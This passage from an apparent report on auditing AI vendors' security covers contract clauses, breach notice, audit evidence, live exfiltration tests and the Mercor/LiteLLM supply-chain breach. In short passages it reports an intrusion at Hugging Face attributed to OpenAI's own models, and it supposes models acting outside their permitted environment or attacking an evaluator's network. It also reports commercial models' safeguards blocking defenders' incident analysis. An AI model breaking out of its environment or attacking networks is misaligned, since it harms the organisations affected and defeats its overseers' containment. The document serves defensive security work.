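### Flow-down to fourth parties

A flow-down clause requires the vendor to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) sets strict flow-down terms for financial firms. Where a supplier subcontracts a service that supports a critical function, the subcontractor must give the financial firm the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the supplier does. The supplier remains responsible for the subcontractor's work. It must announce material changes in time for the firm to assess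 them, and it can't make them until the firm has approved or the notice period has passed without an objection. If the supplier ignores an objection, the firm can end the contract.

Under this arrangement, a developer consents if it doesn't reply to a notice. A developer that copies the clause therefore needs someone to read the notices, and the auditor should check when that person last replied to one.

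Many contracts require only that the vendor "ensure its subcontractors maintain appropriate security", which gives the developer no right to check that they do. The auditor should ask for the vendor's signed agreement with each subcontractor, with prices blacked out if necessary, and check that it includes an audit right. A labelling firm with 40 employees probably won't have persuaded a global cloud company to accept one. If it hasn't, the developer has to decide whether to keep its materials off that cloud, because an audit clause that the vendor can't fulfil offers no protection.

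Even financial regulation doesn't require firms to monitor the whole subcontracting chain. According to Jones Day's *Uniform Standards for ICT Subcontracting in EU Financial Sector* (2025), the final EU subcontracting rules dropped a draft article that would have imposed broad monitoring obligations.

### Breach notice in hours

If a thief needs 22 hours to copy the weights, and the vendor notices early and tells the developer within four hours, the developer may still have time to stop the transfer. Drafters tend to borrow a 72-hour deadline from the GDPR, but that would allow the vendor to report the theft on the third day, after the thief had finished copying, and still comply with the contract.

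When the clock for breach notice starts matters as much as how many hours the vendor has. According to Foley Hoag's account on Mondaq, the intrusion at Hugging Face began around 11 July 2026, and the company detected it around 13 or 14 July. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. A clause that starts the clock when the vendor "confirms" a breach could be read to allow a week of investigation first, so the clock should start when anyone at the vendor suspects a breach. Logs matter too, because no notice clause can shorten the time before a vendor detects an intrusion, which was two or three days at Hugging Face.

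> The Vendor will call the Developer's security contact within four hours after any member of its staff first suspects that someone has accessed, copied, changed or disclosed the Developer's Materials without permission, or that a model has acted outside its permitted environment. The Vendor will not wait to confirm the suspicion. Within 24 hours it will send a written account of the systems, accounts and materials involved, and it will update this account daily until the Developer agrees that the incident is over. The Vendor will require its suppliers to report any such suspicion to it within two hours. The Vendor will preserve all relevant logs and machines, and will change them only to stop further loss.

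The breach notice clause will make a vendor report many false alarms, and the vendor may object to this. The developer should accept the false alarms, because staff who expect a reprimand for one will wait until they are sure before reporting. To test the clause, the auditor gives the vendor's night shift a realistic exercise and measures how long the staff take to call.

The developer should promise notice in return. If its model attacks the evaluator's network, the evaluator needs to know just as quickly.

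### Help with investigations

After a breach, the developer will want to interview people, copy disks and capture the contents of memory before anyone restarts the machines. A vendor that charges by the hour has little reason to hurry, and one that fears a lawsuit may stop answering. DORA requires suppliers to help with an incident connected to their service at no extra cost or at a price fixed in advance. The contract should also state how soon the vendor's engineers must be available and allow the developer's own investigators on site.

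The two sides should also agree on which tools investigators will use. According to Mondaq, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team switched to openly available models on its own machines. Attack logs can contain passwords and parts of the stolen material, so the contract should specify where investigators may send them.

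### Suspension

The developer should be able to suspend access immediately on reasonable suspicion, without first proving that the vendor did anything wrong. Standard contracts often require a "material breach", written notice and 30 days for the vendor to fix the problem before the developer can act. That works for late invoices, but it would let someone stealing data or weights keep their access for a month.

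DORA lets a financial firm end a contract if there is evidence of weaknesses in how the supplier manages technology risk, even if no incident has happened. An AI contract should let the developer suspend the vendor's access on the same ground, since an audit finding such as shared administrator passwords is reason enough to act. The auditor can check whether suspension works by asking the developer's staff to suspend one test account and timing how long it takes.

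A developer could suspend an evaluator to stop a test that is going badly, so the contract should require a written security reason and a quick review for any suspension.

### The end of access

DORA requires financial firms to have exit plans and, for critical services, a transition period during which the supplier keeps working. After a suspected theft, a transition period would leave the weights on the compromised machines. A contract with a host needs both a planned exit and an emergency exit. The planned exit gives the developer time to move customers elsewhere. In an emergency exit, the developer withdraws the keys at once and accepts an interruption in service. The European Commission's 2024 regulation requires firms to test their exit plans periodically. The equivalent test for a developer is to check that a second host can take over.

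An orderly exit has several steps, and their sequence matters.

1. The vendor sends the developer the logs and any finished work.
2. Accounts, open sessions and access tokens expire.
3. The developer replaces every password and key that the vendor's staff knew.
4. The vendor deletes its copies, and its suppliers delete theirs.
5. The developer destroys the encryption key.
6. The auditor tries the old credentials and examines what remains.

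If the developer destroys the key first, it may make its own evidence unreadable. During a dispute or investigation, the parties should preserve what they need before deleting anything.

Accounts should have an end date from the day they are created, so that ending access doesn't depend on a manager remembering to close them. Closing an account may not end a session that is already open or cancel a token issued to another program. Replacing keys, known as rotation, cuts off access through secrets that several people shared. Links need a separate check, because a folder that anyone can open stays open after accounts are closed. Hurel and colleagues cite a Business Insider report that an Anthropic contractor had left open a folder with guidance on websites for fine-tuning work, though there was no evidence that anyone misused it.

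Deleting files by hand is unreliable because copies accumulate in backups and on spare disks. Destroying an encryption key can make all the encrypted copies unreadable at once. The developer encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a master key that never leaves its own hardware. Each time the vendor's server starts, the developer's system must decrypt the first key. Once the developer destroys the master key, nobody can decrypt the stored copies, including forgotten backups.

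This works only if no other copy of either key exists. The vendor's server held the first key in memory while running, and a program or person could have saved a copy. The developer may also have a backup of the master key. Key-management services often wait several days before destroying a key in case the customer made a mistake, so the auditor should confirm when the key was destroyed as well as when the request was made.

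Nobody can prove that every plaintext copy (one readable without a key) is gone. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and an auditor can search only the places they know about and can enter. A search for the file's hash will miss a compressed copy, because compression changes the hash. A portable drive in an employee's home won't appear in any inventory.

The auditor can shorten the list of possible leaks. The developer's record of unlock requests shows which machines obtained the key and when. For each machine, the auditor can find out who had administrator rights, what left it over the network, and whether crash reports saved its memory to disk. If the weights were unlocked only inside a trusted execution environment, far fewer people could have copied them. The auditor can then report that no copy remained on the systems examined, and should list those systems.

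Contracts usually also require the vendor to provide a signed deletion certificate. A senior person should sign it, and it should list the systems, dates, methods and exceptions. A general statement such as "We have deleted all data in line with our policy" is close to useless as evidence, but the developer can at least check specific claims and sue if they are false.

### RUSI's list of contractual controls

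Hurel and colleagues recommend contract terms for evaluators, sorted by the risk each one addresses.

| Risk | Contractual controls | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Intellectual property protection; data destruction | Both |
| Capability reconstruction | Non-compete terms; ban on distillation-style logging | Both |
| Jailbreaks | Responsible disclosure agreement | Both |
| Weaponisation | Report of dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours; legal protection for good-faith research | Both |
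| Accidental exposure | Incident notice; joint security standards | Both |
| Stolen credentials | Breach notice; joint security standards; security assessment before access | Both |
| Lingering access | Expiry date; termination procedures; identification of dormant accounts | Both |

The developer is responsible for every technical control in the scheme, such as automatic expiry of credentials. Sharing responsibility for the contract makes sense because both sides sign it, but the contract should still name one person for each duty. Otherwise, it will be unclear who is accountable when something goes wrong, and each side may assume the other is looking for dormant accounts when neither is.

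The list has no row for model manipulation, although the matrix in the same report treats it as a separate risk. A contract with an evaluator that fine-tunes models should therefore forbid changes outside a separate copy and require the evaluator to report any it makes by accident. Many evaluators and labelling firms work for several developers, so a broad non-compete term could drive away the best of them. A ban on using one developer's materials for another's project protects the same secrets with less risk of losing good vendors. None of these terms should stop an evaluator from publishing what it finds about a model's safety.

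### Liability, insurance and trade secrets

Suppose a labelling firm earns $3 million a year from a developer and its contract caps liability at one year's fees. If the firm leaks a model that cost $300 million to train, the developer can recover at most 1% of that cost. It may recover less, because such contracts commonly exclude lost profits, which are the largest part of the developer's loss.

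A developer can ask for a higher liability cap for breaches of confidentiality, or for no cap for deliberate misuse. Large providers resist this, but small vendors may agree because they couldn't pay in any case. A firm with $2 million in the bank takes on little extra risk by agreeing to a $100 million cap, because it couldn't pay that much.

Insurance pays only up to the policy limit and may not cover the event. Foley Hoag, on Mondaq, advises companies to check whether their cyber policies exclude losses caused by AI systems and whether they pay when a company's own AI harms somebody else. It also expects underwriters to watch how companies contain AI agents, and thinks premiums could rise. DORA requires testers who imitate attacks on financial firms to be fully insured, including against misconduct and negligence. A developer could require the same of a large evaluator. A nonprofit with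 ten employees might not find a policy it can afford, in which case the developer could pay the premium or reduce the evaluator's access.

Trade-secret law can reach people who never signed the contract, such as a rival that knowingly buys stolen weights. But in both the United States and the EU, the owner has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A developer that sent its weights to a host it had never examined would find this harder to show. Audit records help if they show that the developer found problems and had them fixed, but they weaken its case if the same serious finding appears three years in a row. Even a successful claim won't restore the secret once the weights are on a public file-sharing network, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to obey a court order.

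A vendor can also go bankrupt while it holds the developer's materials. DORA requires financial firms to consider insolvency law before they sign and to have contracts that guarantee the return of their data. The developer should do both, but an administrator selling the vendor's computers may not know what is on the disks. If the disks hold only encrypted weights and the developer has the master key, a buyer can't use the weights.

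## Collecting evidence and judging what it proves

Even if the contract gives the auditor access to the vendor's building, the vendor can fill the visit with presentations and documents that describe its security without showing whether it works. The auditor should decide beforehand what evidence would settle each question and what to do if the vendor offers weaker evidence.

### From questionnaires to continuous monitoring

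*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the information an auditor might see into four groups: structural (e.g. policies), procedural (e.g. control designs), operational (e.g. interviews and incident records), and technical (e.g. logs and code). The paper was written for developers' internal auditors, but vendors have the same four kinds of information. The ranking below uses finer categories and runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

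| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the vendor claims | The person answering may not know, or may have another system in mind |
| Policy document | What staff are supposed to do | Staff may ignore it |
| Certificate | An outside body found a working process for managing security | It contains no test results and may cover a different office |
| Assurance report | An outside accountant tested listed controls | The vendor chose the controls and the systems |
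| Configuration export | Who has which permissions at that moment | Someone may have exported the wrong system or edited the file |
| Log sample | What people did | The system may not record every event, and an administrator may have altered the log |
| Live test | Whether a control stopped one attempt on one day | Another route may be open |
| Continuous monitoring | Whether the control keeps working between visits | An absence of alarms may mean the sensor has failed |

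The order applies only to the question of whether a control works on the machines that hold the developer's materials, and it can change for other questions. For example, a live test in November gives no evidence about whether a control worked in February, so a Type II assurance report on the past twelve months, which gives some evidence, would rank above it.

How the evidence reached the auditor also matters. A screenshot from the vendor's sales team is much weaker evidence than an export that an administrator produces while the auditor watches. The auditor should choose the accounts, see the command run and record the file's hash before anyone can edit it. If the questionnaire lists 12 people with access and the export lists 19, the auditor should rely on the export and find out why the vendor didn't know.

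Gomez and colleagues point out that technical information gives better assurance but also creates a security risk. They suggest remedies such as clean rooms, where auditors read sensitive records without taking them away, and access that expires. A vendor auditor can do most of the reading at the vendor's office and leave with notes and hashes.

### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

Vendors usually offer a SOC 2 report first. These reports follow standards set by the AICPA, the professional body for certified public accountants (CPAs) in the United States, and only a CPA firm can give the opinion. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a report can address security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The article also says that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance", so a "SOC 2 compliant" badge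 on a website is marketing.

ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are international standards for management systems, the processes an organisation uses to assess risks, choose controls and correct failures. The International Organization for Standardization publishes the standards but leaves certification to independent bodies. A national accreditation body should have approved the certifier.

| | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 |
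|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A CPA firm | A CPA firm | A certification body | A certification body |
| Time covered | One date | A past period, usually 3 to 12 months | Three years, with yearly check visits | Three years, with yearly check visits |
| Subject | Design of the listed controls | Design and operation of the listed controls | How the organisation manages information security | How the organisation manages its development or use of AI |
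| Detailed test results | No | Yes | Not in the certificate | Not in the certificate |

A Type I report dated 31 March can show that the vendor had a sound approval process for new accounts on that day, but not that anyone followed it in April. A vendor that holds weights should therefore supply a Type II report.

The auditor should first check that the report's system description covers the cluster, rating tool or test server that the developer uses. If it doesn't, the rest of the report is of little use. The auditor should then check the end date, because a report that ends in December 2025 gives no evidence about November 2026. Vendors often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", in which their own managers state that nothing important has changed. Such a letter is no stronger as evidence than a questionnaire.

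A "qualified" opinion means the CPA firm found a significant failure. Even a report with a clean opinion can list exceptions in its table of tests, near the back. For example, the table might show that two of 25 departed employees kept their accounts for more than a week. The CPA firm may reasonably have judged this tolerable for the company as a whole, but the developer still needs to know whether either account could access its weights.

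The report lists excluded suppliers as "subservice organisations". The CPA firm leaves a supplier's controls out of its tests under the carve-out method and includes them under the inclusive method. If a labelling firm's rating tool runs on a carved-out cloud, the report covers only part of the path the ratings take to the model. The report will also list duties for the developer as the vendor's customer, such as telling the vendor when an employee with an account leaves. If the developer neglects these duties, the vendor's controls may not work.

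An ISO certificate is often a single page with one sentence on scope. A scope of "Provision of annotation services from the Manila office" leaves out the firm's other offices and perhaps its software team. The auditor should ask for the latest certification audit report and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor uses and its reasons for omitting others. ISO 42001 concerns AI, but it deals mainly with responsible management, including a system's effects on people, so a vendor could hold the certificate and still share administrator passwords.

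By default, none of these documents addresses whether anyone could copy the weights. The SOC 2 criteria and the ISO standards are general enough to apply to a payroll company, and the vendor applies them to the assets and risks it has identified. If the vendor hasn't listed checkpoints as an asset, an accountant can correctly find that access to "production systems" needs approval even though there are copies of the weights in a crash-report folder. A developer with the right to request changes to the report can ask for a specific control, such as "No account outside the approved list can read or decrypt weight files, including backups and crash reports."

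### What the AI Controls Matrix adds

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a list of controls for AI systems. Under its auditing guidelines, the auditor collects any SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 reports and confirms that they cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. An auditor who does only this will catch many irrelevant certificates.

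Before sampling models, the auditor gets an inventory of every model the company developed or changed in the period and compares it with training logs, code repositories and deployment records to find any missing models. A vendor auditor can check lists of accounts and copies of the weights the same way. Other checks cover where the company stores its passwords and keys, how often it replaces them, and whether it monitors the open-source software it relies on.

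An auditor of a labelling firm will have to skip or adapt many of the guidelines, and some are loose. For example, to check the security of programming interfaces, the auditor has to verify that "measures and processes exist", which a vendor could satisfy with a document. The matrix is a good source of questions, but the auditor has to decide what counts as a pass and choose evidence strong enough to show that the vendor meets that standard.

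### One control, from criterion to retest

Suppose a host runs a developer's model and promises that only named people can read the weights. This promise is too vague to test, so the auditor first turns it into a criterion: on every system that stores or runs the model, including backups, only people on the developer's approved list can read or decrypt the weights, or give themselves that access.

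The criterion for judging a vendor should come from the developer's needs. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) examines reviews of whether a company adheres to its own framework, but a vendor can adhere perfectly to its own policy even if that policy allows too much.

The population is every account that could be used to violate the criterion. The host supplies a list of 12 people, but the auditor starts by having an administrator export permissions from the storage system, the servers, the key-management service and the backup software. The exports contain 19 accounts, 13 belonging to people and six to automated programs.

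The auditor checks all 19 accounts rather than a sample. For each personal account, the auditor checks whether the owner is on the approved list and still needs access. For each automated account, the auditor finds out who could log in with its password. A script then compares every read of the weights in the past six months with the approved list, and an engineer who isn't on the list tries to open a harmless file stored under the same permissions.

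The auditor finds two exceptions. The thirteenth person moved to another team in April but kept her access. The backup program's account can decrypt the weights, and its password is in a shared vault that 40 technicians can open, 36 of whom are not on the approved list. In total, 49 people can read the weights, although the host named 12.

The auditor grades each finding by what someone could do with it.

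- **Critical:** someone without approval could take the weights now. The host contains the problem the same day.
- **Serious:** a control has failed, but another one still stands in the way. The host has 30 days.
- **Minor:** the control worked, but the records are incomplete. The host has until the next scheduled audit.

Both findings are critical, whether or not anyone has stolen anything. The shared password is worse, because the log would show only the backup program's name, not which technician had used the password.

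The host removes the engineer's access and changes the password that afternoon. To keep the same faults from returning, it also gives the backup program permission to copy encrypted files without decrypting them, and links the personnel system to the access list so that a job change removes access automatically. Meanwhile, the auditor looks for reads by the backup account outside its normal schedule. Finding none is reassuring but not conclusive, because a careful technician could have copied the files during a backup.

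The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for retesting models after repairs, and accounts need a retest too. A month later, the auditor repeats the exports, tries the old password and checks everyone who has changed jobs since the first visit. The auditor closes the findings only after these checks, because an email from the host confirming the repair would be the same kind of evidence as the list of 12 names.

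### How many accounts to check

Auditors sample because checking everything is expensive. If a fraction *p* of accounts is faulty and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, each check misses a fault with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* checks miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one fault is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 2% of accounts faulty, 25 checks give 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. The auditor would need 149 checks for a 95% chance.

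| Share of accounts that are faulty | Chance that 25 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 29 |
| 5% | 72% | 59 |
| 2% | 40% | 149 |
| 1% | 22% | 299 |

Finding no faults in a sample of 25 accounts is weak evidence that the rest are sound. At 95% confidence, it rules out only fault rates above about 11%, so a company with 300 accounts could still have about 30 faulty ones.

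The formula assumes a population much larger than the sample. In a group of 300 accounts with six faulty ones, 117 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if only one account is faulty, 25 checks have a 25 in 300 chance of finding it, or about 8%. The auditor would have to check 285 accounts to reach 95%, so it is simpler to check all 300.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor picks the accounts at random and recognises any fault in them. If the vendor picks the accounts, the formula does not apply. It also does not cover an insider who has deliberately hidden a second way in where auditors rarely look.

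Sampling is suitable when the auditor wants to know how often something goes wrong and a single failure does little harm, for example when checking whether raters completed their security training. Where one fault is enough for a theft, the auditor should check every account that can read the weights, every key that decrypts them, every stored copy and every route exempt from the egress limit. A script can do much of this in minutes if the vendor's records are in order.

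### Safe live tests

A live test should never put the real weights at risk. The contract provides the right to run tests, but each test also needs a short written plan that names the systems, the hours, the people who know about it and someone who can stop it at once. A vendor that rents its servers may also need its cloud company's permission. The staff who respond to alarms shouldn't know the exact time, since the auditor wants to see how they respond on an ordinary day.

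A planted marker file is the simplest test. The auditor creates a file of random data with a name and size like a real checkpoint's, and stores it next to the weights with the same permissions. An approved user opens it, and the auditor checks that the log names that user. Someone without approval then tries to open it, which should fail and set off an alarm. The auditor should also compare the alarm settings for the marker with those for the real files, because a vendor could monitor the marker closely and neglect the weights. The file can stay in place after the audit, when nobody has a legitimate reason to open it.

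The second test is an agreed attempt to move dummy data out to a server the developer owns. Random data is best because it can't be compressed, so the transfer takes a realistic time. The auditor tries several routes, such as a web upload, a personal cloud account, a portable drive and the connection used for backups, and records how much data got out before someone noticed and how much before someone stopped it. At 100 megabits per second, a thief who goes unnoticed for three hours can take 135 gigabytes, or 13.5% of a 1-terabyte model.

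One test transfer should be slow enough to stay below any speed alarm. Removing a terabyte at 5 gigabytes a day would take 200 days, but the auditor doesn't need to wait that long, because two weeks without an alarm already shows that nobody is adding up the daily totals.

In a timed revocation drill, the auditor logs in with a test account, keeps the session open and creates an access token. The developer then orders the vendor to cut off the account. The auditor keeps trying the password, the open session and the token, and notes when each stops working. The password might fail after four minutes while the session stays open until the evening. The auditor measures revocation time up to when the last of the three stops working.

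An auditor who gets dummy data out of the vendor's network has proved that the control failed. If every attempt fails, a more skilled attacker might still succeed, so the auditor should list the routes tried and avoid writing that data "cannot leave" the network.

Continuous monitoring repeats some of these checks between visits. The developer can receive each day's access list, the volume of outgoing data and the hashes of running models. It can also add remote attestation if the hardware supports it. Opening the marker file at an unannounced time each week will show whether the alarms still work.

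### Independent and competent auditors

An assurance report is only as reliable as the examination behind it. In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous author who claimed to be a former customer, accused Delve, a startup that sells software for obtaining certifications, of faking its customers' compliance. DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that the company produced false evidence and wrote conclusions that audit firms merely approved.

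Delve denied this. According to TechInformed, it said that it doesn't conduct audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors give the final opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It later offered free re-audits and penetration tests. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes the founders calling the posts a "coordinated smear campaign". However, Observatorio Global UDLAP, summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network and that its chief executive admitted it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. That admission doesn't establish fraud, and the specific accusations, which come from an anonymous source, remain disputed.

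One reported customer was LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many AI models. TechInformed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work. The same month, attackers put password-stealing code into LiteLLM's open-source package, which led to a breach at the labelling firm Mercor. Digital Today, also citing TechCrunch, reports that LiteLLM then left Delve. In Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta*, LiteLLM's chief executive announced that it would seek new SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 assessments through another company and find independent auditors.

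LiteLLM completed the SOC 2 part, according to its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. But on 21 October 2026 it published another compromised version. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) describes malware that stole cloud passwords and AI providers' keys. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May and led to the theft of three access tokens.

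Neither attack proves that an examiner did poor work. Jeff Brown, a security adviser, explains in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that a Type II report attests that specific controls worked during a limited period and was never meant as a security guarantee. An auditor can look for an exposed key directly by searching the vendor's public code and asking the vendor when it last replaced each important key.

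Accountants also worry about fast, cheap reports. The Journal of Accountancy quotes Terry O'Brien, a CPA who complains of firms whose reports are identical apart from the customer's logo. Rushed examiners may also rely too much on what the vendor tells them. The AICPA now advises the reviewers who check CPA firms to compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, if they see signs of elevated risk. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* lists identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests as warning signs. A developer with many vendors can compare their reports in the same way. If a labelling firm and a compute provider have reports with the same tests and sample sizes, the developer should call the CPA firm.

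An auditor may also depend on whoever brings in the work. The AICPA's ethics staff warned in April that business arrangements with SOC 2 tool providers can threaten auditors' independence. The developer should ask who chose the auditor, who paid, whether the fee depended on the result or deadline, and whether the auditor had helped design the controls. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and take cooling-off periods when moving between audit work and the industry. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

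An independent auditor may still lack the skills for the job. Before hiring a team, the developer can show it a diagram of a model service and ask where readable copies of the data or weights could appear. A good answer will include crash reports, backups and temporary files. If no single firm has all the skills, one can lead and bring in specialists, but the lead auditor should remain responsible for the conclusion.

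### How much confidence the audit supports

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels help with the last judgement, how sure the auditor can be. They designed the levels for audits of AI developers, so the last column below only roughly adapts them to vendors.

| Level | How the auditor reaches a conclusion | What can escape it | Closest vendor audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Over weeks, relying heavily on what the company states | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Document review with interviews |
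| AAL-2, moderate | Over months, mainly from direct evidence | Faults in unsampled systems; long-running concealment | Repeated site tests with exports and logs |
| AAL-3, high | Over years, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | A permanent team at a major host |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuously, with unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Wholly new methods of evasion | None at present |

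Audits are estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the upper levels, though these estimates are very uncertain. A vendor audit should cost less because it doesn't have to assess a model's abilities or an AI company's whole approach to safety. Even so, few labelling firms could pay for months of inspection by several customers.

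A vendor auditor should state what they saw and what they had to assume, rather than simply borrow a label such as AAL-2. A three-day site test uses direct evidence, as AAL-2 does, but it lacks the months of work and the breadth that AAL-2 requires. The auditor could instead write, "On 12 March, all 18 accounts that could read the weights on the named cluster had the developer's approval. We relied on the host's word that no other copy existed."

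Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The conclusion above should expire if the host moves the model to another cluster or changes its backup software, even if the next audit is ten months away.

The level of confidence should also match the type of attacker. At AAL-2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. But RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, and the malicious insider could be the administrator who produces the export. To support an SL3 claim, the auditor needs evidence that one employee acting alone could not have falsified, such as the developer's own record of every request to decrypt the weights, checked against the host's logs.

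## Auditing data labellers

Most of what a developer could lose at a labelling firm is text that hundreds of temporary workers must read to do their jobs. The firm can't lock this text away without stopping the work, so the audit has to focus on who the workers are, what each can open and how quickly their access ends.

### How a labelling firm works

Mercor, a San Francisco labelling firm, had about 400 full-time employees in July 2026 and paid its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. The contractors typically work part-time online.

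Recruitment is fast. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, found Mercor on LinkedIn, had a video interview with an AI agent and was working two weeks later, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei*. Recruitment can also reveal a developer's plans, since competitors who see an advertisement for 300 tax lawyers can infer that the next model is meant to be good at tax law. The vendor is left holding recorded interviews and identity documents, and an impostor has to pass the screening only once.

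A labelling firm that can't find enough workers itself may use a recruitment agency, whose staff then know who works on which project. A flow-down clause can extend the developer's terms to the agency. The auditor still has to find out whether the agency checks workers' identities or assumes that the labelling firm does.

Kozak's team of 40 writes requests for a model based on invented cases, such as a social history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan. Other contractors review the model's answers, and she thinks that hundreds of people work on the project. Raters work on a task platform, a website that shows the request, the answers and a rating form. Anyone who can browse the whole queue can see which tasks the model keeps failing. Mercor did not tell its contractors whose AI they were training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training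 AI*. This is a weak way to hide the developer's identity, because contractors may recognise the model by its style.

Instructions change often, so project managers tend to keep them in shared online documents and answer questions in chat channels. These documents may be the firm's most valuable assets. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. A vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint for the model to practise in, and hires consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good slide deck. The developer then scores the model's attempts against the rubric and rewards the better ones, a method called reinforcement learning. Someone who stole the rubric and the practice program could train their own model the same way.

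Even one line of a rubric can reveal something useful to a competitor. For example, if medical raters must deduct ten points when an answer gives a dose without asking about allergies, a competitor who sees this rule learns that the developer considers this a serious mistake and that its model probably still makes it.

The task platform also has to send requests to the unreleased model, which requires the model's network address, its name and a key. All three may be in the vendor's code or chat history, and an outsider who finds them may be able to use the model without having any of its files.

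### The Mercor breach

The attack on Mercor started in other organisations' software. A group known as TeamPCP attacked Trivy, a security scanner, and used that attack to obtain the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that passes requests to AI models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The LiteLLM team ran Trivy on its own code and believes the attackers got in that way. TeamPCP then used the credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages.

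The poisoned versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). They searched the victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and access keys, and sent what they found to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the package to PyPI, noticed that the project owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. A vendor that relied on that page for news could have missed the attack.

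Mercor publicly confirmed on 31 March that the attack had affected it, according to the law firm Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026). Both the law firm and The Next Web date the poisoned package to 27 March, which is three days too late, so an engineer relying on that date would have searched the wrong day in Mercor's installation records.

Mercor confirmed few details of the incident. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company told Fortune it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were at work. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had up to 4 terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors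 talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about the gang. The gang may have used a password that the poisoned package had collected, but Nolan found no clear account of how it got the data.

The Next Web reports the 4-terabyte total as fact but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. According to those sources, the gang took 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. If those figures are right, nearly three-quarters of the data concerned people who worked for Mercor or applied to it. The total is a poor measure of what the developers lost, because the grading instructions for a whole project might be only a few megabytes.

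The Next Web, citing WIRED, reports that the breach may have exposed how Mercor's customers select data, label it and plan their training. Mercor later said an internal investigation had found "very limited" effects on customer and contractor data, according to Outlook Business. Because Mercor had a reason to play down the loss and the gang had a reason to exaggerate it, an auditor should record both accounts as claims and ask for the storage system's log of reads and outgoing transfers for late March.

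Mercor's customers reacted to its data breach in different ways. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and told the Wall Street Journal that it was investigating, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Anthropic had not commented publicly on its own exposure by 4 April, although The Next Web lists it among the companies investigating.

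Mercor's customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, twice its value before the breach, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. A developer therefore can't count on lost business to make a labelling firm improve its security.

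Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April. HR Dive counted at least four cases that month in the federal court for Northern California. The claims included negligence, breach of an implied contract and breach of privacy. By 23 April there were at least seven cases, PYMNTS reports. One plaintiff, Lisa Gill, alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud, and blames Mercor for relying on an open-source component without monitoring it properly. Another suit, reported by Bloomberg Law, also names LiteLLM and the certification company Delve, and is based partly on an Illinois law about AI analysis of video interviews.

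Mercor strongly disputes the claims. The workers are suing over their own data, so even if they win, developers whose instructions leaked will have to rely on their contracts with Mercor.

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The company withheld it from general release and gave about 50 organisations access for defensive work. A small group on the chat service Discord gained unauthorised access to it the same day.

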